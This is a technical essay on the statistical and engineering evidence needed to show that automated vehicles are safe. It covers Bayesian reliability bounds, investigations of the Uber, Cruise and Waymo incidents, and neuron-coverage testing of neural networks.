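Aircraft software raised this problem long before automated cars did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure is likely to keep going. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and an observer with no prior information about it. The probability of a further $t$ hours without failure is then

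$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t=t_0$, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has one chance in eleven of running for another 10,000. A 95 per cent chance of continuing without failure extends only to the next 53 hours or so, a nineteenth of the time already observed.

Critical aircraft systems are usually required to have a catastrophic failure rate of no more than about $10^{-9}$ per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour mission, or about $10^{-10}$ per hour. At that rate, a single copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

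Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement as a possible way round this. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would bring the program to the required level, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before. Makers of automated vehicles can point to a similar trend, the falling number of times per mile that a human driver has to take over. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider extrapolating it useful for planning but not a basis for safety decisions.

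Cars may need to approach the aircraft figure. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be "nowhere near good enough", because 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster. They infer that the target could plausibly be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. For a target 100 times better, the bound requires 30 billion miles without a death.

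### How prior confidence changes the sum

Regulators can certify aircraft to $10^{-9}$ because they have evidence besides tests, and the safety record supports their decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how to combine the two kinds of evidence with conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a limited, defensible belief about the system and assumes the worst about everything else. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults, $n$ hours without failure make another $10n$ failure-free hours likely.

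A simple version of the calculation goes as follows. Examination of the design gives the assessor 95 per cent confidence that there are no faults, in which case the software never fails. The other 5 per cent covers a faulty system with an unknown failure rate $q$. After $n$ hours without failure, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of another $t$ such hours:

$$P=\frac{0.95+0.05\,e^{-q(n+t)}}{0.95+0.05\,e^{-qn}}$$

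The assessor uses the value of $q$ that makes $P$ smallest, rather than an estimate of $q$. A large $q$ lowers $P$ only slightly, because a system that failed often would probably have failed during the test, and a tiny $q$ also has little effect, because the failure would probably come after the period of interest. For $t=10n$, $P$ is smallest, at 96.4 per cent, when a fault causes a failure about once in $4n$ hours.

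| Starting point | Another $n$ hours without failure | Another $10n$ hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No prior information | 50% | 9% |
| 50% confidence in no faults | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 95% confidence in no faults | at least 98.7% | at least 96.4% |

Most of the assessor's final confidence comes from the prior. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults can expect, before any testing, at least a 95 per cent chance of failure-free operation for any length of time. The test raises this to 96.4 per cent for the next $10n$ hours. Littlewood and Strigini made the same observation in 1993. In one of their examples, an observer who needs a median time to failure of $10^6$ hours but can test for only $10^3$ hours must essentially believe before testing that the median is $10^6$ hours.

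In conventional engineering, that belief comes from examining how the system was designed and built. Bloomfield and Rushby say the examiners must show that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any code that serves no requirement does no harm. This evidence comes from inside the system, and it can justify the belief when no feasible amount of testing can.

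Could an assessor of an automated car start from "no faults"? *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects the idea, because the software relies on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task. Zhao, Salako and colleagues therefore use a weaker prior. The assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the car meets an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The worst prior that fits this belief puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the rate $p$ that the assessor wants to rule out. If no one dies, the miles needed for 95 per cent confidence in $p$ are approximately

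$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}\right)$$

With $p$ set to the human rate of 2013, the formula gives these distances:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 75% | 171 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues report the 10 and 90 per cent cases, and the other rows follow from their formula. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles correspond almost exactly to a prior of 50 per cent. When deaths do occur, the method can require far more miles than standard Bayesian priors. In an example with 43 deaths, an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence would need 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers, compared with about 6 billion under the standard priors.

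### What could supply the prior for a neural network

The table shows how many miles of driving other evidence could replace. If examining a driving network raised an assessor's confidence from 50 to 75 per cent, the network would need about 100 million fewer miles of driving, but the increase in confidence would be difficult to justify.

A good record with earlier systems gives only limited evidence that the next one will succeed. For an observer with no prior knowledge of a development method, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed again, after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. This estimate also assumes that the new system is similar to the earlier ones, and software engineers have no agreed measure of similarity.

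*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests using generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. These bounds usually assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data. For the pedestrian detector that has partly learned zebra crossings, a bound derived from recordings of well-lit main streets would not apply to dark side streets.

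Zhao, Salako and colleagues see more promise in a separate safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car. If the subsystem is simple and avoids machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional means, and confidence in it carries over to the whole car. The researchers also list simulation and formal verification of the network as possible sources of confidence. Simulation, however, only adds further behavioural evidence, and it can't reveal failures in situations the scenarios omit.

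Feature inspection could contribute too. Finding that the detector relies on stripes gives the assessor a specific reason to lower the prior, but finding nothing wrong is a reason to raise it only if the inspection would probably have found a flaw. Suppose that the assessor starts at 50 per cent, and that 90 per cent of networks that meet the goal pass inspection. If 30 per cent of those that don't meet it also pass, a clean result raises the prior to 75 per cent, which saves about 100 million miles of driving. If 80 per cent of them pass, the prior rises to only 53 per cent, which saves about 11 million miles.

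Those percentages are invented. Real ones would require records of whether networks that inspectors cleared later proved good or bad in service. Even conventional software engineering lacks such records. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program turned out to be false. Zhao and colleagues describe choosing suitable priors for automated vehicles as an open problem.

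Small doubts about the prior matter a great deal. Strigini (2025) gave a workshop audience an example in which engineers claim that a mishap has a probability of $10^{-7}$ per mission. If there is a 10 per cent chance that their analysis is wrong and the true figure is $10^{-2}$, the probability to believe is

$$0.9\times10^{-7}+0.1\times10^{-2}\approx10^{-3}$$

This is 10,000 times the claimed value, and almost all of it comes from the doubt. This doubt is reasonable even in mature industries. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where assessments made before operation were badly wrong.

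### Gaining confidence from early deployment

A new system can enter service with only enough evidence to support its first period of use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose deploying it in stages, with safe operation at each stage supporting a larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby give figures for a system that must run for $10^9$ hours over its whole life. In the first year only a few copies are in use, for perhaps $10^5$ hours in total. With a strong prior, $10^4$ hours of testing are enough to support that year. If nothing fails, the $10^5$ hours then support about $10^6$ more. If this continues at a factor of ten per stage, the operator reaches $10^9$ hours in five stages.

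Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, objects to this approach when the confidence comes only from tests and experience. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, his objection does not apply where there is justified confidence beforehand. Koopman also points out that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider it ethically sound, because the risk is tolerable at every stage and the operator uses experience to reduce the estimated risk further. They compare this to the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable".

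Their reply works for an aircraft if engineers have thoroughly examined its design. For a neural network, it depends on a prior that nobody yet knows how to justify. Without a justified prior, the chance of completing the first year without a failure is one in eleven after $10^4$ hours of testing. The argument about early users is also weaker on the road, because many of the people at risk are pedestrians who never chose to try the technology.

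Bootstrapping assumes that each stage is free of failures. When an aircraft does have a failure, the operator has to report it, investigators look for the cause, and the regulator can order a correction or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults this way significantly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect.

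### When the statistics apply

All these calculations assume that the trials are random samples of real use. If the company with the zebra-crossing detector drives 300 million miles on main streets without a death, it has an upper limit on the death rate for main streets. Driving more miles there would not extend that limit to side streets at night. Testers have to sample from the operational profile, and Bloomfield and Rushby stress that simply using a system "randomly" does not do this.

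The trials should also be independent. Consecutive miles on one road in one rainstorm are not, because a condition that makes the car fail in one mile is likely to persist into the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends the conservative method to cases where assessors doubt that the trials are independent.

Someone or something also has to judge correctly whether each trial was a failure. If the judge misses half of all failures, a clean record of $n$ trials supports only the weaker limit of $6/n$. Now that computers can easily run enormous numbers of tests, Littlewood and Strigini consider the trustworthiness of the judge and the test equipment a more important source of doubt than the number of tests.

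A safety system's intervention is hard to judge because it changes the outcome. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can overrule a car's planned path. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not prove the braking was necessary. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, using a model that may be wrong. The same problem arises when a safety driver takes control of a test vehicle.

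The record must also be detailed enough to distinguish types of failure. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log shows only "four failures", the monitor could have missed anywhere from zero to four dangers. They find that assessors who use such coarse data may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. An assumption that is cautious when calculating one quantity can be too lenient for another.

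### A new city or a retrained network

The system and its surroundings also have to stay the same, which they seldom do for long with automated vehicles. Developers retrain their networks, and operators expand to new cities. Discarding all the earlier miles after each change would waste evidence, but counting them in full assumes that the change made no difference.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues look for a middle way. Suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, which with their 90 per cent prior is enough to support the human death rate there. The company now wants to support the same claim for city B. The assessor has confidence $\phi$ that the car is at least as safe in B as in A. The number of new miles required depends strongly on $\phi$:

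| Confidence that B is no worse than A | New miles needed in B |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure exceeds the 69 million miles that the company would need to support the claim in A, starting with no miles driven. This is because the assessor in A had 90 per cent confidence that the car met its engineering goal, while the calculation for B replaces that belief with the weaker one that B is probably no worse than A. An assessor with an independent reason to trust the car in B should add it to the calculation.

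*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example that does include such a belief about both settings. A car that has operated in autumn and winter now faces spring and summer, when 9 per cent of scenarios are difficult instead of 14 per cent. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is no less safe in the new season. A thousand failure-free scenarios from the old season then count for as much as about 120 from the new one. With 200 new scenarios, adding the old thousand raises confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 84 to 90 per cent. More old scenarios would add little, because the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable would remain.

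Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work, but Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply their formula to software versions, with $\phi$ as the confidence that the new version is no worse. This confidence is hard to justify for a retrained network, because retraining can alter any of its weights, whereas a programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can often show which functions it affects. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even in conventional software, there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. Feature inspection might help by comparing the old and new networks. If the new version has begun to rely on stripes, the assessor should not count the old version's miles as evidence for it, even if its average test score has risen.

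### Whether scenarios can replace miles

Scenario tests seem to offer a cheaper route to a failure rate than miles do. Zhao and colleagues give this idea a statistical form in their 2025 paper. They define the probability of failure per scenario, $\theta$, for a scenario drawn at random from real traffic. (This $\theta$ is a failure rate, unlike the prior confidence above.) If the scenarios fall into $m$ types, then

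$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\theta_i\,w_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the failure rate within type $i$ and $w_i$ is that type's share of traffic. A tester can measure each $\theta_i$ separately in simulation, but still needs traffic data for the shares. Each $\theta_i$ is also subject to the $3/n$ bound. After 1,000 passes in every type, the upper limit for each type is about 3 in 1,000, and averaging these limits by traffic share also gives about 3 in 1,000.

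They also compare how well the two approaches find faults. Suppose a car has one fault, which causes failure in a proportion $q$ of real scenarios, and the developer removes it completely once a test reveals it. After $t$ tests drawn at random from traffic, the expected failure rate is $q(1-q)^t$. After scenario-based testing, with $t_i$ tests of type $i$ and a probability $d_i$ that each reveals the fault, it is

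$$q\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-d_i)^{t_i}$$

Take 100 scenario types, 1,000 tests, and a fault that affects 1 in 2,000 real scenarios. Random testing misses it 61 per cent of the time. Scenario-based testing gives each type ten tests, so the result depends on where the fault is:

| Where the fault is | Chance that each test of that type reveals it | Chance that scenario-based testing misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
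| A rare type, 0.1% of traffic | 50% | 0.1% |
| A common type, 5% of traffic | 1% | 90% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that neither approach is always better. Scenario-based testing works well when failures cluster in a type of scenario that is rare on the road, such as pedestrians at night away from crossings, provided that somebody has listed that type. Driving many miles is better at exposing a fault spread thinly through ordinary driving.

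Neither approach removes the need for real driving. Zhao and colleagues check a simulator by comparing its estimated failure rate with the rate in a sample of real scenarios. Their example uses near misses, which occurred in 17 of 500 real scenarios. Deaths are so rare that a sample of this size would almost certainly contain none, and a simulator that never produced a fatal crash would appear to match it perfectly.

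### What a fleet's crash record can show

Crash records from driverless fleets avoid the simulator problem because the miles are real, but they can settle questions only about common outcomes. Kalra and Paddock describe an early comparison by Blanco and colleagues of human drivers with Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo. By 2015 the fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles and had been in 11 crashes, two with injuries and none fatal. Blanco and colleagues found signs that the fleet had fewer crashes that damaged only property than human drivers did, but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

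Injury rates can be compared after far fewer miles than death rates. By 2020, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Over that distance, human drivers would have caused about 15 reported injuries on average, which is enough for a rough comparison, but only 0.2 deaths, with an 80 per cent chance of causing none. Driving 20 million miles without a death is therefore very weak evidence that a car is safer than an average human driver.

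The human benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures omit 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes, whereas a company may record every minor collision. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because vehicles improved, so a fleet of new cars should have a lower death rate than average even with human drivers. The average also includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times higher. A fleet confined to city streets in good weather does not face the same mix of roads and weather as the country as a whole.

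A large reduction in injuries makes a reduction in deaths more likely, but deaths can rise while injuries fall. A fleet could avoid most everyday collisions and cause 80 per cent fewer injuries than human drivers, but sometimes fail to see people on dark roads and kill at twice the human rate. Over 100 million miles, it would cause about 15 injuries where human drivers would cause 77, a statistically clear improvement. It would cause about two deaths instead of one, but there is an 11 per cent chance that it would cause none, and even two or three would not be enough to show that it was more deadly than the average driver.

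## Road failures and which kind of evidence could have caught them

Driverless fleets have not driven far enough to establish their rate of fatal crashes, but investigators can reconstruct a single failure to a fraction of a second. One can then ask whether the situation belonged in any reasonable set of test scenarios, whether a design review would have revealed the fault, and whether only feature inspection could have. Investigators establish what the car did and sometimes why, but they seldom address these questions, so the answers here are judgements based on the facts they published and made with hindsight.

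### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the vehicle's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, at about 350 feet, and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

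| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
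| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. As a result, for about four seconds it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

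The situation clearly belonged in the scenario set. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which represented jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing, although the NTSB wrote "occasionally" in its analysis. The NTSB considers people crossing away from crosswalks a risk that anyone testing in a city should anticipate.

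Road experience had not exposed the fault. Uber's fleet had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and in the company's record of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, no test vehicle had hit a pedestrian. By the $3/n$ rule, 50,000 trips without a pedestrian collision rule out only a rate above about one in 17,000 trips. Operators who took over in time would also have kept some software failures out of the crash record.

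A design review would very likely have caught the main faults, which a reviewer could have found in the specification or the code. The software made no provision for a pedestrian intending to cross away from a crosswalk, discarded an object's tracking history each time it reclassified the object, and delayed emergency braking. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber changed its software after the crash, and in Uber's own simulation the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

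The NTSB report does not explain why the classification kept changing. In one passage, it attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. Taken literally, that would be a real case of the zebra-crossing shortcut. But elsewhere the report describes the crosswalk as mattering only for path prediction, and implies that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks. The bicycle is at least as plausible an explanation.

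To find out whether the bicycle or the lack of a mapped crosswalk affected the classification, an investigator would need the software version from the crash and the raw sensor data. They could then run two behavioural tests, replaying the data first with the bicycle removed and then with a crosswalk added to the map. Feature inspection would become useful if neither change made a difference, or if the investigator wanted to know what other objects could keep the software from recognising a person in the same way.

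### San Francisco, 2023: a pedestrian under the car

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, including a partly redacted technical report by the engineering firm Exponent.

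The pedestrian had first walked across the Cruise car's lane. As she crossed, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a machine-learning component predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. Oncoming traffic then blocked her, and she stopped in the next lane. The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the other car were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. The other car hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and within a second the Cruise software was no longer tracking her continuously. Immediate braking when she entered the Cruise car's lane would have avoided any contact, but the software did not command braking until half a second later.

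The software wrongly identified the impact as a side collision, so it commanded the car to pull over out of traffic. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. One of its cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because its wheels were slipping.

It is debatable whether a reasonable scenario set would have included this case. Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once in every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive 30 to 300 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one such collision.

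Two scenarios much simpler than the full sequence would have tested the relevant behaviour: a pedestrian who stops in the next lane in front of a moving car, and a collision that leaves somebody on the ground close to the wheels. A tester would be unlikely to write down the full sequence, but it seems reasonable to expect a company that operates driverless cars in a city to test both simpler scenarios. Cruise took about three weeks to work out when the faulty response could recur, by searching its driving data and running simulations, though by then it knew what to look for.

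A design reviewer could have found the hazard without foreseeing the hit-and-run. The car decided whether to stay put by classifying the impact, so the reviewer could have asked what would happen if the classification was wrong. The car might drive on with a person underneath it before remote assistance staff had looked at the video. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed an override from those staff before moving again. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure as a source of the crash, which suggests that much of the problem was what Cruise had designed the system to do.

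The failure to keep tracking the pedestrian is a better candidate for feature inspection. Koopman's account does not establish whether the perception network failed to represent a partly hidden body as a person, or represented it correctly and other software then discarded the result. With the camera frames and the trained network, an investigator could check whether the activations normally associated with people rose when the legs were in view. If they did, the fault was in the later processing, and retraining the detector would not fix it. Cruise's remedy was to update the collision detection subsystem. The recall report does not mention the prediction or the lost tracking.

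### Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between two parts of the software. The software had long had features that keep the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes determined that the waiting car was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on to clear the way.

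Any American scenario set should include a stopped school bus, but the faulty version would have passed a test that ended when the car stopped. The test has to continue until the bus pulls in its stop arm, with the bus placed so that the car might seem to be blocking it. Waymo's recall report does not describe the tests before the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether they omitted this situation or included it without triggering the fault. Behavioural evidence from public roads eventually exposed the fault. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

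A reviewer of the whole design might have noticed that school buses fall under two rules that can conflict, one requiring the car to wait and the other to get out of the way. Waymo's fix makes waiting take precedence. A review limited to the August changes could easily have missed the conflict, because the rule about priority vehicles had not changed and had not caused this behaviour before. For the same reason, miles driven with the earlier software were poor evidence of how the new version would behave near school buses.

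The recall report does not specify whether the new prediction method was a trained network or what in the scene affected its output. If it was a trained network, feature inspection might show which cues led to the wrong prediction about the bus. But an investigator with both software versions could run them on the same recordings of stopped buses and compare the predictions, which would expose the change without feature inspection.

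Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, but the school-bus violations continued. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine what caused them and whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

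At least one of the later incidents involved a human mistake. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus.

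Neither feature inspection nor a simulation of the software alone would have predicted the assistant's answer. Design reviewers could have asked why a single wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the car asked the assistant. The network may have been unsure whether the signals were active, or Waymo may have programmed the car to ask in all such cases. The system's estimate of whether the signals were active, just before it sent the question, would help settle this. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

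### Waymo and freeway construction zones, 2026

Six times in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. It attributes the Bay Area incidents to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

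If the system recognised the zone and entered it to avoid something else, it weighed the two hazards wrongly, and testers could look for this error by combining a lane closure with a second hazard. If it did not recognise the zone, the network may have learned too narrow a pattern, such as one that responds to a dense row of cones but hardly at all to a closure sign. A learned feature is probably more likely to have been at fault in this case than in the other three.

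Roadworks are already part of the five-layer scene model, and tests that varied the signs and the spacing of the cones could also have revealed the weakness without feature inspection. An investigator would first need the logs from each event to see whether the system's model of its surroundings contained a construction zone. If it did not, the investigator would then add and remove signs and cones in the recorded images and observe both the output and the activations. Waymo's remedy improves recognition and also changes the priorities, so its success would not show which had caused the failures.

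Some recall reports make it clearer whether detection or response failed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane and slowed down, but might not stop. The failure was in how the cars responded to the flooding, since they had already detected it.

### How far four cases can be trusted

A single case can disprove a general claim. The Tempe crash, for example, shows that a company can list a hazard without controlling it. Uber prepared its operators for jaywalkers, but its software did not include jaywalking among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. The four cases cannot show how common each kind of fault is. None is a clear example of a fault that only feature inspection could have caught, but even if the cases were a random sample, that result would be compatible at 95 per cent confidence with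 such faults making up just over half of all failures.

The sample is also skewed towards faults that an engineer can state in a sentence, such as a missing rule or a wrong priority, because these cases all have published explanations. If a car brakes late because its detector relies on zebra stripes, the record may include only the late detection of the pedestrian. Regulators also tend to start by asking about behaviour. In its 2025 letter to Waymo about the school buses, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, NHTSA said it aimed to identify the scope of the problem and find similar incidents.

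Hindsight also favours design review and scenario testing, because anyone who knows how a crash happened can name the rule or test that would have prevented it. This objection applies less to the Tempe crash than to the Cruise crash, because Uber had identified the hazard beforehand. A fairer comparison would give separate teams of reviewers, testers and feature inspectors the same systems as they stood before release, including some that later proved sound. It would then count the faults each team found and its false alarms. The comparison would require manufacturers to hand over design documents and trained networks for cars that never crashed.

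## Structural coverage and formal verification of neural networks

An assessor can apply structural coverage and formal verification to a trained network without working out what any part of it represents. Structural coverage, which software engineers have long used on ordinary programs, measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the network. Formal verification uses a program to prove a statement about every input in a defined set, such as that the network's output stays within limits.

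### From conditions in a program to neurons

Aviation engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the program those tests exercise. For the most critical software, the standard DO-178C calls for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program brakes if there is an obstacle ahead and either the gap is short or the closing speed is high. Four tests are enough:

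| Obstacle | Short gap | High closing speed | Brake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The first two tests differ only in the obstacle, the first and third only in the gap, and the last two only in the closing speed. If the tests written from the requirements never show that a condition affects the outcome, engineers look for a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that does something the requirements don't call for.

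This measure reveals almost nothing about a neural network, because the program that runs it performs the same multiplications and additions for every image. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and, in many networks, outputs zero if the sum is negative. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of tests and $f(n,x)$ the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, neuron coverage at threshold $t$ is

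$$\text{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N : f(n,x)>t \text{ for some } x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

The simplified zebra-crossing detector can serve as a tiny network. It has one neuron for body shape and one for stripes, and it reports a pedestrian when their sum reaches 0.6. With a threshold of 0.25, coverage grows as follows:

| Test | Body neuron | Stripes neuron | Output | Coverage so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
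| Day, elsewhere | 0.9 | 0 | pedestrian | 50% |
| Night, zebra crossing | 0.4 | 0.3 | pedestrian | 100% |
| Night, elsewhere | 0.4 | 0 | nothing | 100% |

Neuron coverage measures only whether each neuron has ever been on, but the detector fails when the stripes neuron is off. The tester therefore reaches full coverage before testing the scene in which it fails.

Neuron coverage varies widely on real networks. Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, through three networks and covered 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100 per cent, and reports that faulty behaviour in corner cases can remain even at that level of coverage. The difference probably comes from the networks and thresholds, so a coverage figure means little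 unless both are reported with it.

The DeepXplore tool also generates tests. It alters an image until the outputs of several networks trained for the same task differ, while trying to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. When the outputs differ, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the image first.

### Finer measures

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes the main later variants, which divide neurons' behaviour more finely. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's output range into $k$ sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the range seen in training, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it. Top-$k$ coverage counts the neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test input.

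K-multisection coverage would require a test in which the detector's stripes neuron is near zero and a test in which the body score is weak. A daytime scene away from a crossing satisfies the first requirement, and a night scene on a crossing satisfies the second. No test has to combine the two conditions, because coverage is measured separately for each neuron.

Sign-sign coverage adapts MC/DC to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. According to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), it measures whether switching one neuron on or off independently switches a neuron in the next layer. Daytime scenes don't satisfy this criterion for the stripes neuron and the detector's output, because removing the stripes lowers the total from 1.2 to 0.9 and the detector still reports a pedestrian. The tester needs a scene where the body score is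 weak and the total crosses the threshold only with the stripes. The night scenes with and without a crossing provide such a pair, so this criterion could lead the tester to the flaw.

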